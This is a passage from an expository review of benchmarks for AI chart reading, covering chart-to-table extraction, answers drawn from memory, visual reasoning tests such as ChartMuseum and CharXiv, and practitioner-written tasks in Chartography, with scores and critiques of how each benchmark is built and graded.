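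Some questions depend on visual details that are lost when a chart is converted to a table. One example is whether the average of all the bars for "identity theft" is greater than the highest grey bar. DePlot's table lists 66, 17 and 16 for identity theft but doesn't record colour. FlanPaLM correctly calculated the average as 33, used 26 as the highest grey value and answered yes. Codex used 79 and answered no. Yes was the right answer, but 26 belonged to a light blue bar, so a grader that checks only the final answer would give FlanPaLM full marks for a guess.

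Liu and colleagues planned to add colours and other visual attributes to the tables. This question could then be answered from the table, but the table would also be more like a description of the picture. Whether a question requires the image therefore depends partly on how much visual detail the table includes.

On PlotQA the pipeline scored 66.6%, against 91.5% for MatCha. Missing colours and shapes account for some of the difference, but MatCha had also learned PlotQA's templates from its training questions, whereas the language models in the pipeline had seen one example. MatCha even beat the human annotators, who scored about 80%. The pipeline's errors therefore don't show that a third of PlotQA requires visual reasoning.

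### Checking whether a table is right

A table extracted from a chart can contain all the right numbers but match them to the wrong labels. Suppose a program extracts the four values in the invented library chart correctly but assigns Ashby's 24,000 loans to Dene and Dene's 63,000 to Ashby. An older measure of extraction accuracy, which Masry and colleagues used for ChartQA, would give this table a perfect score because it compares the extracted numbers with the correct ones without regard to their place in the table.

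Liu and colleagues replaced it with a measure that matches entries by their row and column names before comparing the values. For an extracted value *p* and a true value *t*, the relative error is

D = min(1, |p − t| / |t|),

and an entry's score is

(1 − difference between the names) × (1 − D).

Errors above a set threshold earn no credit. In the library example, the names match exactly. Brook and Cray score 1 each, Ashby scores 0 because its value is more than double the true one, and Dene scores at most 0.38. The table therefore scores at most 0.60 overall.

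The choice of measure can change a system's score considerably. On PlotQA's charts, ChartOCR, the extraction system that Masry and colleagues adapted, scores 81.0 out of 100 by the older measure and 60.1 by the newer one, while DePlot scores 97.1 and 94.2. When six researchers rated 50 extracted tables by hand, their ratings correlated much more strongly with the newer measure (0.87) than with the older one (0.46).

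However, DePlot's training data included PlotQA-style charts. On ten charts from an unfamiliar source, its score fell to 78. It had trouble when there was other text nearby and when arrows connected labels to bars or slices.

### Extraction as a job in itself

Many users want only an accurate table from a chart. Two tests from 2026 examine chart-to-table conversion on its own, and neither suggests that the problem is solved.

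*ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) contains 568 pages with 1,039 charts from business and government documents. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells one of the systems they tested. Each system receives a full page, including the text around the charts, and has to turn the charts into tables. The researchers then check for up to ten known data points per chart, each with its value and labels. If the chart prints the value, the table must match it exactly. Otherwise, the default tolerance is 1%, five times stricter than in ChartQA. For Brook's 41,000 loans, that would allow an error of 410, or about two pixels on a plot area 400 pixels tall, so reporting the nearest gridline would no longer be good enough.

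LlamaIndex's own system scored highest on charts, at 78.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 65.2% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 64.8%, while Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 got 13.8%. Three commercial document parsers scored below 2%.

Some of these scores are weak evidence of how well a system sees charts. Zhang and colleagues explain that many parsers skip charts or return loose text with no table. The open model Qwen3-VL scored 28.2% with instructions to describe figures briefly and no mention of converting charts. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a small advantage because a Gemini 3 Flash agent drafted the answer key before people corrected it.

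*ChartArena* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of images. Its 2,400 charts, half in English and half in Chinese, include radar charts, box plots, flowcharts and mind maps as well as the usual bar, line and pie charts. They are split equally among clean digital images, photographs of printed charts and photographs of hand-drawn charts. Because models answer in many formats, the researchers convert each answer about a numeric chart into a list of name, heading and value before comparing it with the answer key.

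Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but averaged only 59.2 out of 100 on the English charts and 73.2 on the Chinese ones under the most lenient of the test's three tolerance levels. Its English scores were 92.5 for pie charts, 57.9 for bar charts and 31.8 for radar charts, which plot values along spokes from a central point. Peng and colleagues take the low radar scores as a sign that models find visual estimation difficult. Photographs were also hard. HunyuanOCR, a small document-reading model, scored 56.3 on digital images of numeric charts and 37.4 on hand-drawn ones.

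A model's score also depended on the format it used to write the table. Qwen3.5 scored 56.0 on the numeric charts when it used Markdown and 46.9 when it used JSON. The charts and the scoring were the same, so some apparent failures to read charts may be trouble with the output format.

These results show that recovering a table from an unlabelled chart is a demanding visual task. A question that can be answered from that table can therefore still test vision, though it tests little reasoning over shapes. If the chart is labelled, a model can read the printed values and skip recovering the table as well.

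### Answers from memory

A model may not need the chart at all. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *See or Recall*, tested this by asking GPT-4o the same questions with and without the image. They used three existing sets of questions:

- VLAT, a multiple-choice test of how well people read charts, with 53 questions about 12 charts;
- VILA, a larger test on the same model, with 1,103 questions that a language model wrote and experts checked;
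- the 1,250 machine-generated test questions from ChartQA, which require a short written answer.

The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o got right. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Test | With the chart | Only with the chart | With or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 67.9 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| VILA | 67.8 | 21.2 | 46.6 |
| ChartQA | 84.5 | 68.5 | 16.0 |

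On VILA, GPT-4o could have got more than two-thirds of its correct answers without seeing a chart. Many of those questions ask what a chart is about, and their wording tends to reveal the answer.

Memory does not explain all of this. One VLAT question asks for the range of oil prices in 2015. Without the chart, GPT-4o chose the right option and appeared to draw on recall, explaining that prices that year had moved between about $37 and $61 a barrel. When Li and colleagues also removed every mention of oil and the year, leaving only "What was the value range?" and four pairs of numbers, the model still chose correctly in 90% of 30 attempts. It did so by picking the option that covered the combined range of two others.

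The pattern holds for VLAT as a whole, where GPT-4o averaged 57.6% with the charts and 42.7% without them over 30 runs. It still scored 37.4% without the charts when the researchers also removed the names and dates. Most of its success without charts therefore came from the answer options or from luck, and recall added about five points.

Recall clearly mattered for some questions. GPT-4o always correctly named the website with the most visitors in 2010, with or without the chart. Replacing the websites' names with codes reduced its accuracy with the chart to 43%.

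ChartQA answers are much harder to guess because the questions aren't multiple-choice. In a sample of 50 questions, GPT-4o got 14% right without the chart, and none when the names were also removed. With the chart, removing the names lowered its score only from 92% to 86%.

Memory probably explains a modest part of GPT-4o's ChartQA score. The 16% doesn't measure how often the model relied on memory, because a model that can answer from memory may still use the chart when it has one. The experiment also doesn't separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of ChartQA itself, whose questions and answers are public. It also leaves out the human-written half of the test, where answers often depend on a calculation that is unlikely to appear in the training data.

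The other 68.5% of the questions did require the image, but this is limited evidence of visual reasoning, because a model also needs the image to copy a number from a label.

Memory can also make a score too low. Li and colleagues drew charts in the style of VLAT with random numbers but kept the real names. One chart of smartphone makers showed Apple with the smallest market share. GPT-4o usually got this wrong, and one of its replies described Lenovo as the smallest in the chart. When letters replaced the company names, the model was right every time. Across all the charts with random numbers, removing the names raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 43% to just over 62%. Telling the model to focus on the chart made no significant difference.

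Inventing the numbers is therefore not enough if a model can still guess the answer from familiar names. *MapQA* (Chang, Palzer and colleagues, 2022) is more thorough. It contains three sets of 20,789 maps that shade each American state by value. The first set consists of published maps from the health-policy organisation KFF. The second shows the same data redrawn in many styles. The third uses invented data, with titles such as "The Number of ... in the USA" completed by a random common noun. A model may know which states have the most hospitals, but it is unlikely to have learned a ranking for a random noun. Since the second and third sets are drawn the same way, a difference in scores between them would point to the data rather than the style.

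### Questions for the eye

Tang and colleagues went further and drew charts with no text to extract and no facts to recall. Their 13 questions cover histograms, density curves, line charts, scatter plots and violin plots, which show the spread of data as an outline that is wider where values are more common. Typical questions ask which histograms have a long tail to the left, which line is the most volatile, or which scatter plot has the tightest clusters. Each image contains three to nine sets of data, in separate panels or overlaid.

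Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily as the number of histograms in an image grew, while people remained almost perfect. On the other chart types, people did at least as well as the model, whose accuracy tended to fall or level off as the images became more crowded.

Part of the decline could come from errors accumulating across panels. Finding every left-skewed histogram means judging all of them, so a model that judges each one correctly 95% of the time would get a four-panel image entirely right about 81% of the time and a nine-panel image about 63% of the time, if its errors were independent. Its accuracy would fall on larger images even if it had no special difficulty with complexity. Either way, the model made visual mistakes that people hardly ever made, and the images had no printed values it could use instead.

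The clearest evidence in the ChartMuseum paper comes from synthetic charts, which let the researchers remove all the text and change only the number of data sets.

The synthetic charts can't show whether the weakness matters on charts that people publish. The ChartMuseum benchmark addresses this with 1,162 questions about 928 charts from 184 websites. Thirteen computer science researchers chose the charts and wrote the questions without help from language models. Another researcher answered each question independently and resolved any disagreement with the person who wrote it. The process took about 20 minutes per question.

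Each question had to have at least four possible answers, which rules out yes-or-no questions. The question writers also avoided asking for exact values on unlabelled charts unless the value fell on a labelled tick mark. Most questions about such charts ask for a comparison, so the answer is a name or a category and needs no margin of error.

The researchers sorted the 1,000 test questions by the kind of reasoning they call for. They judged 510 easiest to answer by eye and 123 answerable almost entirely from text. Another 133 need both, and 234 can be answered either way. One of these 234 asks which American city has the highest rent as a fraction of income. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided each city's rent by its income and found that New York had the highest ratio, 0.971. A person can see this at once, because New York's rent bar covers nearly all of its income bar.

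A question about plastic waste shows what it means to need both. The chart is a flow diagram of the 8.3 billion tonnes of plastic ever produced, and the question asks how much was recycled before being incinerated. The diagram prints no such figure. It shows that 6% went to recycling and that 1% came back into use. It also shows that 59% ended up discarded in total, of which 55% had been discarded after a single use, so the remaining 4% must have passed through recycling first. That leaves

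6% − 1% − 4% = 1%,

or 0.083 billion tonnes. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to follow the streams to know which numbers to subtract. OpenAI's o3 missed the 4% that went from recycling to the dump and answered about 0.4 billion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both replied that the chart did not contain the answer.

The table gives accuracy by type of question, in per cent, when the test came out in 2025.

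| Model | By eye | Both needed | Either way | Text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.6 | 55.6 | 69.2 | 88.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 78.9 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.4 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 68.3 | 38.5 |

Every model did far better on the text questions, while people did better on the visual ones. Tang and colleagues took the majority answer of three people on each of 100 sampled questions, and 93 of these answers were right. The majority was right on 56 of the 57 visual questions, which implies 37 of the other 43, or 86%. The sample is small, and individual scores ranged from 76% to 96%, but the visual questions were clearly not the harder ones for people, which suggests that the models' gap doesn't only reflect question difficulty.

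The researchers also examined 50 wrong answers each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding the text questions. Errors in arithmetic or in understanding the question were rare. The models more often picked out the wrong coloured or patterned object, or misjudged which of several things was larger. In 16% of its errors, Claude took a poor approach, in which it either tried to extract values where a visual comparison would have worked or gave up. Gemini sometimes estimated the heights of bars that it only had to compare, and got the estimates wrong.

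The best models now score above 80% on ChartMuseum, a level they could not have reached by improving on text alone. The benchmark has 510 visual questions and 490 others. A model that answered all the others correctly would still need 310 of the visual ones, or 61%, to score 80% overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 53% of them correctly. A model that only matched Gemini on the other questions would need about 87% of the visual ones. Models have therefore become better at answering questions that the annotators thought easiest to do by eye, although a model that can crop the image or measure it with code may be answering them quite differently.

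## Tasks that short factual questions leave out

Nearly all the questions described so far have a single right answer, usually a number or a name, but people also use charts for tasks that don't. An analyst compares this year's chart with last year's and explains what changed. Someone checking data looks for clusters and outliers in a scatter plot. A reader asks one question, then another that depends on the first, and may find that the chart doesn't contain the answer. Readers may also have to interpret a chart correctly despite a misleading design.

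Since 2025, researchers have built tests that cover each of these. Most still ask for a short answer, because short answers are easy to mark.

### More kinds of question

Three of ChartQA's five authors also worked on its successor, *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,341 charts and 1,948 questions. The published version gives 99 sources for the charts, while the preprint gave 157 for the same number of charts. A third of the images are dashboards (258), which show several charts on one screen, or infographics (190), which mix charts with illustrations and text.

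The researchers measured how varied the images were using CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers representing its content. By this measure, the average distance between pairs of images was 0.53 for ChartQAPro, about twice that for ChartQA (0.26) or CharXiv (0.27).

More than half of the questions (1,081) call for calculation or visual reasoning, as many ChartQA questions do, but with more steps. The rest are conversational (311), fact-checking (244), multiple-choice (214) or hypothetical (98). Some questions involve several charts, and some have no answer at all. For example:

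- **Conversational.** Three linked questions concern a chart of tweets per day. The first asks how many peaks one period has (two), and the second asks which event caused the biggest spike in another period (the Wilson non-indictment). The third asks whether "this" is the largest peak in the graph (yes), so the model has to work out which peak "this" means.
- **Multi-chart.** From an image with several charts, the model has to find the difference in vaccination rates between two ethnic groups aged 65 to 69 (5.50%).
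- **Unanswerable.** The question asks for the total number of hospitalisations on 31 August, which the chart doesn't give. The correct reply is "unanswerable".

The hypothetical questions are simpler than they sound. One asks what the percentage of small business owners identifying as male would be if it fell by ten points. To get the answer, 63%, the model only has to read 73% from the chart and subtract ten.

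Masry and colleagues call the questions human-written, but that overstates the human role. Team members wrote a first set and then had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude generate more. They discarded the simple ones and revised the unclear ones. They later tested versions of all three models, among others.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 90.5% on ChartQA. On ChartQAPro it scored 55.81% when told to reason step by step and 43.58% when asked for the answer directly. People scored about 85%. The table gives the step-by-step results by question type, in per cent.

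| Model | Reasoning | Multiple choice | Conversational | Fact-checking | Hypothetical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.6 | 78.0 | 43.8 | 65.2 | 46.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 51.5 | 69.2 | 43.8 | 67.6 | 39.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 61.7 | 33.9 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 33.0 | 46.3 | 37.6 | 50.4 | 29.7 | 37.2 |

The fact-checking scores look better than they are. Each claim is either true or false, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right. If Claude knew the answer to a share *k* of the claims and guessed the rest, then

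*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.652,

which makes *k* about 30%. The same reasoning applied to the multiple-choice questions, which have four options each, gives about 71%. Fact-checking may therefore have been Claude's weakest category, even though its raw score there was the second highest.

On ChartQAPro, Claude scored 58.2% on bar charts, 57.4% on dashboards and 59.3% on infographics. Its bar chart score was more than 30 points below its ChartQA score, so dashboards and infographics do not explain the drop. Harder questions must account for some of it, and missing data labels may too. Masry and colleagues note that most ChartQA charts have their values printed on them. When they examined 150 answers to ChartQAPro questions, they found that the proprietary models failed mainly at reading values, often because a chart was crowded or had no labels.

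Models also differed in how often they correctly identified questions that had no answer. Gemini Flash 2.0 got 63.1% of the unanswerable questions right and 51.4% of the others, while Claude got 48.0% and 57.6%. These figures and the overall scores imply that about 19% of the questions are unanswerable, so a program that always replied "unanswerable" would score about 19%, compared with 11.1% for Llama 3.2 Vision when asked for direct answers. A good score on unanswerable questions could mean that a model checks whether the chart has the information, or only that it replies "unanswerable" too often. The score on answerable questions helps to distinguish the two. The small open model InternVL2.5-8B got 53.9% of the unanswerable questions right but only 31.4% of the rest, which looks more like overuse of that reply.

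By April 2026 small models had passed Claude Sonnet 3.5. Vero Q3T-8B, which has eight billion parameters, leads Wizwand's leaderboard *Chart Question Answering on ChartQA Pro* with 62.9, and OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano has 56. The leaderboard includes none of the largest models of 2026, which can presumably do better, so 62.9 is a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Large developers do use ChartQA Pro. For example, ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists it as one of four measures of document and chart understanding.

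### Describing how two charts differ

ChartQAPro's multi-chart questions still have short answers. *ChartDiff* (Ye, 2026) instead gives a model two charts and asks for a written comparison. Software plotted its 8,541 pairs of charts from real data on subjects such as trade, share prices and the weather. The charts in a pair differ in only one respect, which may be the country or company, the period, or the quantity measured. Most charts show 6 to 12 data points per series.

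One pair of charts shows tariffs in the Maldives and Venezuela, first for 2000 to 2009 and then for 2010 to 2019. According to the reference answer, tariffs in the Maldives were stable at around 20%, then collapsed in 2012 and later rebounded, while Venezuela's declined steadily and then became relatively stable. An analyst might write a similar description, and a single value could not convey these changes.

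Ye produced the references by giving the underlying data to either GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote a comparison. The other model accepted or rejected each comparison, and a person then checked the accepted ones. Ye scored the answers with ROUGE, a measure of shared wording similar to BLEU, and also had GPT-5.4 judge them. The table gives results on the 1,500 test pairs. The ROUGE scores are for single words and are out of 100, and the judge's scores are out of 5.

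| System | ROUGE | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0 | 4.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2 | 4.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.5 | 4.58 |
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 4.23 |
| DePlot, then GPT-5.4 | 50.8 | 3.58 |
| ChartGemma | 51.5 | 2.00 |

The two measures give nearly opposite rankings. Summaries by ChartGemma, a small chart model that Ye trained on 6,041 of the pairs, share the most words with the references but get the lowest mark. The model had evidently learned how to phrase the comparisons but not how to get them right. A summary that says a tariff rose when it fell can still match the reference in every other word.

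The judge is a better measure, and its scores for 300 answers correlated closely with human scores (0.91). But those answers came from models of very different quality, and a judge that can separate good answers from bad ones may still be unable to rank the best. The judge, GPT-5.4, also helped write the references and gave itself the highest score. Its lead of 0.09 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model.

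Ye concludes that comparing charts remains a significant challenge for current models. The results do not support this for the strongest models, which scored close to full marks. Charts with several lines lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's mark only from 4.82 to 4.65. The conclusion fits smaller models better, such as Qwen3.5-9B, which averaged 3.65 overall and 3.20 on charts with several lines.

Writing a long answer doesn't necessarily take more visual reasoning than giving a short one. Ye also had GPT-5.4 compare charts without the images, using only tables extracted by DePlot, the chart-to-table program from 2022. On grouped bar charts this pipeline scored 4.65, against 4.88 for GPT-5.4 with the images. It failed on pie charts (1.24), possibly because DePlot had not been trained on them. It makes sense that the tables were nearly enough when the extraction worked, because the models that wrote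 the references had only the data, so nothing in a reference depends on how the charts look.

### Finding groups and strays

Scatter plots are harder to replace with a table. A list of a few hundred coordinates contains the same clusters and outliers as the plot, but a person would struggle to find them. *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)* (Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find clusters and outliers in images of scatter plots.

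Researchers at Feedzai generated sets of points with up to six clusters. Some had background noise or a few distant outliers. The team drew 115 of these sets in each of 15 designs, making 1,725 plots, and gave them to ten models from OpenAI and Google. The five tasks were to count the clusters, draw a box around each one, mark each cluster's centre, count the outliers and mark where they are. Each model did every task with no worked examples, with one, and with several.

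The models were good at counting when given several examples. OpenAI's o3 gave the right number of clusters for 97.2% of the plots, up from 74.5% without examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.6% to 95.7% on the same task, and reached 90.5% on counting outliers.

The examples may have helped by showing the models what the researchers meant by a cluster, more than by improving how well they read the plots. When points are scattered at random, the answer key gives zero clusters, but a person could reasonably call them one loose cluster. Without examples, GPT-4o was right on fewer than 1% of the plots with no clusters. After seeing several examples, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right on all of them.

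Models did much worse at locating clusters and outliers. No model found more than about 20% of the clusters, whether it had to draw boxes around them or mark their centres. The best result for outliers was 65.0%, again from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The marking was strict. A box counted only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 75% of the area the two covered together. For two boxes of equal size, with one shifted sideways by a fraction *d* of its width, the overlap is

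(1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*),

which drops below 75% once *d* exceeds one-seventh. Many people drawing by hand would miss by that much. When Palmeiro and colleagues lowered the requirement to 50%, o3 found about half of the clusters. However, doubling the 10-pixel allowance for centres and outliers did not change their conclusions, so strict marking explains only part of the failure.

A model can apparently count clusters without being able to locate them precisely. Its answers to different tasks could also conflict, for instance if it counted three clusters but drew four boxes. Averaged over all models and prompts, the number of clusters matched across tasks for only 61.4% of the plots, though it matched for more than 90% with o3 and GPT-4.1 when they were given several examples. A test of counting alone would have missed both problems.

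### Charts that give the wrong impression

A misleading chart shows correct data in a way that suggests a false conclusion. If a bar chart's axis starts at 90 instead of zero, a bar for 100 looks twice as tall as a bar for 95. If the vertical axis runs upside down, rising values appear to fall. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) lists 21 such tricks and tests models on 60 combinations of trick and chart type.

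Models do badly on misleading charts, but a low score may also reflect mistakes they would also make on normal charts. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025), ten models did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about misleading charts, while only two did that badly on normal ones. However, the normal charts came with different questions, so the two sets may not have been equally hard.

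For *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) used tables from ChartQA to make 800 pairs of charts, with 100 pairs for each of eight kinds of deception. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one is faithful and the other has a single misleading feature. The question and the correct answer are the same for both, and the prompt contains no hint that anything is wrong.

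Each question has seven ordered options. For a line chart they run from a strong decrease (1) through no clear trend (4) to a strong increase (7), and a script works out the correct option from the data. If *G* is the correct option, *O* the model's choice for the faithful chart and *M* its choice for the misleading one, the pair contributes

|*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*|

to the model's deception score, which is the average over all pairs. Suppose the data show a moderate increase (6). A model that chooses 6 for the faithful chart and a moderate decrease (2) for the inverted one has a score of 4 on that pair. A model that makes the same mistake on both charts gets 0, because the design did not cause the mistake.

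The table gives the scores of six of the ten models. Higher numbers mean that the misleading charts did more damage.

| Model | Inverted axis | Cut axis | Unsuitable chart type | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
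| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.11 | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.57 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.25 |

Inverted axes increased errors by far the most. They moved the answers of every model except the two Gemini models about two or more options further from the truth, which suggests that the other models often described a rise as a fall. Truncated axes increased errors much less, and hardly at all for the Gemini models. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not hold for current ones.

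A low deception score alone doesn't show that a model reads charts well. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL appears less easily deceived than the 32-billion-parameter version, but a model that always chose the same option would score zero, the best possible score. The score is informative only for models that do well on the faithful charts.

The shapes in these misleading charts suggest the wrong answer, and a reader has to use the numbers on the axis to correct it, so relying on the shapes is not always good chart reading. Mahbub and colleagues found that most models did better if they first wrote out the chart's data and axis settings, then answered using both that description and the image. GPT-4o's score, where lower is better, fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.10 to 0.02. Turning a chart into text can bypass visual reasoning, but it is also a sensible precaution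 when the chart is misleading.

It did not always work. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse, with its score rising from 0.11 to 0.14 (higher is worse). In one example, it described the axis as inverted but then answered as if it were not. A model can evidently detect a misleading feature without allowing for it, and a test that only asked models to spot the feature would have counted this example as a success.

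### Why most tests still want short answers

Even ChartQAPro, which has many question types, has answers that average 6.7 characters. It leaves out tasks such as summarising a chart. A summary is harder for a computer to score than a short answer like "63%" because it can be right in many different ways.

Even short answers are hard to settle. When visualisation experts reviewed ChartQAPro's questions, their answers initially matched the originals only 66.17% of the time, and the two sides had to discuss the rest. Reviewers of a summary would also have to agree on what it should mention. In ChartDiff, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely made that decision when they wrote the reference summaries, which human checkers then filtered.

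*ChartAnno* (2026) tests another open task, in which models annotate charts as a designer might, by marking a peak or explaining a sudden drop. In one setting, where models had both the chart's code and its image, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell from 3.93 on simple cases to 3.23 on complex ones, and GPT-5.4's fell from 3.84 to 3.05. Each model's decline is much larger than the gap between the two models, so the results are better evidence that complex charts are hard to annotate than that either model is the better annotator.

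One compromise is to turn an open task into a multiple-choice one, as Mahbub and colleagues did by offering seven descriptions of a trend. This makes marking automatic and allows a precise comparison between two versions of a chart. But the options show the model what to look for. A person asked to describe the same line might say that it rose for years and then levelled off, which none of the seven options describes.

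Another approach is to keep the short answers but ask for more of them. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ChartR*, object that existing tests mainly grade the final answer and ignore the steps before it. They split each question into 4 to 10 sub-questions, which lets them trace an early mistake through the later steps. This suits the long chains of steps that Surge AI considers typical of professional chart reading. But the sub-questions already set out the steps, which an analyst with a new chart has to work out alone.

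## Charts and questions chosen by researchers and by practitioners

Wang and colleagues write that human experts picked and checked everything in CharXiv, their test on charts from research papers. In *Chartography*, Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026) compare CharXiv with their own test of professional chart reading. They do not consider CharXiv's questions expert-written, because graduate students wrote them with help from a language model.

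People reasonably call a benchmark "expert-curated" whether researchers or practitioners chose its charts and questions. A graduate student who reads research papers can tell whether a chart is legible and whether a question about it has one right answer. Knowing what a drainage engineer does when a flow is outside the chart's range takes different training. A model's score on one kind of benchmark is a poor guide to its score on the other.

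### How graduate students built CharXiv

Wang and colleagues began with every preprint posted to the arXiv repository in eight subjects between January 2020 and September 2023. Most figures in research papers are diagrams, illustrations or photographs, so the researchers narrowed the collection in four steps:

1. The researchers used an image model to find the figures that were similar enough to the average chart from older tests (at least 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).
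2. For each subject and year, they drew 750 of these figures at random and showed them to graduate students, ten at a time. From each ten, a student picked one that was a chart and looked different from those already chosen.
3. They removed charts that were nearly identical to others (a similarity of 0.95 or more).
4. They removed charts that were blurry or had no clear labels.

Eight subjects and four years make 32 groups, so the students would have looked at 24,000 figures and picked 2,400. The finished test has 2,323 charts, so the last two steps removed very few.

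The first step favours figures that resemble the charts in FigureQA, DVQA and ChartQA, so it may have excluded unusual scientific plots before anyone saw them. The second favours variety, since a student who has already picked several plain line charts has to look for something different. CharXiv is therefore not a random sample of the charts in research papers. But nobody chose a chart because models had trouble with it, which matters for the comparison with Chartography.

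Each chart has four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions come from 19 templates for tasks such as reading an axis label, listing the names in a legend or counting tick marks. One of the four has no answer. For example, it may ask for the title of a chart that has none.

For the reasoning question, a student saw the chart with ten sample questions and answers from GPT-4V, and could choose one, change one or write a new one. The question had to have a single clear answer that a reader could find from the chart without the caption, the paper or any training in the field. Wang and colleagues criticised an earlier test, MMC, for questions that depend on knowing which algorithm an abbreviation in the legend stands for.

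### CharXiv scores from 2024 to 2026

When CharXiv came out in 2024, GPT-4o did best on it, answering 84.5% of the descriptive questions correctly but only 47.1% of the reasoning questions. The best open model, InternVL Chat V1.5, scored 58.5% and 29.2%.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o guess the answers to the reasoning questions without seeing the charts. The table gives both results as percentages, by answer type.

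| Correct answer | With the chart | Guessing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text printed in the chart | 50.0 | 4.3 |
| Another short phrase | 61.6 | 39.4 |
| Number printed in the chart | 47.8 | 5.6 |
| Another number | 34.5 | 16.2 |
| All reasoning questions | 47.1 | 10.8 |

GPT-4o seems to have done best on questions whose answers were short phrases that don't appear in the chart, but it could guess many of those answers without the image. It could hardly ever guess a label or number printed in the chart, so nearly all of its success on those questions depended on the image. It did worst on numbers it had to work out.

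As with ChartQA, some of the rest may have come from reading text, since in two of the four categories the answer is printed in the chart. Finding the right label or number may require comparing curves or only reading the legend carefully.

Some descriptive questions were much harder for the models than the average score suggests. GPT-4o answered 90% of the questions about patterns in the data correctly but only 60% of those asking for the total number of labelled ticks on both axes. Twenty of the 24 models got fewer than 10% of the tick questions right. Descriptive scores also fell when a figure had six or more panels, by 10% to 30% for proprietary models and by 30% to 50% for open ones. Wang and colleagues suspect the open models had trained on older chart datasets, which have no multi-panel figures. Reasoning scores had no clear relation to the number of panels.

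These results are now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model the company released to selected partners in June, reports a score of 88.9% on the reasoning questions without tools. Anthropic used the 1,000 questions with public answers and had a different model judge the responses, so the score is not strictly comparable with GPT-4o's. However, the change of judge could hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points.

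Much smaller models have also passed GPT-4o. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists 78.8% for Muse Glimmer, an open model designed to run on a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Two open models of about the same size, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, scored 78.4% and 77.7%. These three scores, about one point apart, are too close to show which model reads charts best.

Garre and colleagues report that the best CharXiv result without tools is 93%. They also say that many of the remaining errors on older chart tests come from faulty answer keys, but they give no count. By July, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company had dropped CharXiv from its published results and was reporting Chartography.

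### How practitioners wrote Chartography

Garre and colleagues work for Surge AI, which released Chartography in July 2026 and published the paper in August. The test has only 100 tasks, each with one chart and one question. Each task was written by someone who works in the relevant field, such as a clinician, engineer, scientist or financial professional.

The charts include types that CharXiv's first filter might well have removed: survival curves, which show the share of a group of patients still alive over time; contour maps, whose lines join places with the same value; wind roses, whose spokes around a compass show how often and how strongly the wind blows from each direction; Sankey diagrams, where the width of a band shows the size of a flow; and three-dimensional surface plots.

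Engineering accounts for 34 of the tasks, manufacturing and supply chains for 14, and healthcare and finance for ten each. The other 32 come from the sciences.

Surge AI says that every task begins with a chart used in real work. This slightly overstates the case, because the authors made 19 of the charts themselves. They found the other 81 online, including 15 on Wikimedia sites, nine in publications of the US standards agency NIST and six from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A public-health agency's growth chart is clearly used in real work, but it is less clear whether a chart that an engineer drew for the test should count.

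Question writers had to write the kind of question they answer in their own jobs. They submitted each question with its answer, a list of every value to read and every calculation to perform, and a range of acceptable values if the reader has to estimate. They could not submit open-ended questions or questions that someone could answer without the chart. Garre and colleagues revised the instructions after two pilot rounds of 25 submissions each produced too many open-ended questions, missing ranges and explanations that lacked detail.

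Three more experts then reviewed each task, confirming the reading, checking the range and rewording anything unclear. Tasks that still had no single defensible answer were sent back for revision or dropped.

During this process, the researchers also ran the candidate tasks on leading models and kept only the tasks that at least one model failed in a meaningful way.

### Sizing a riprap apron

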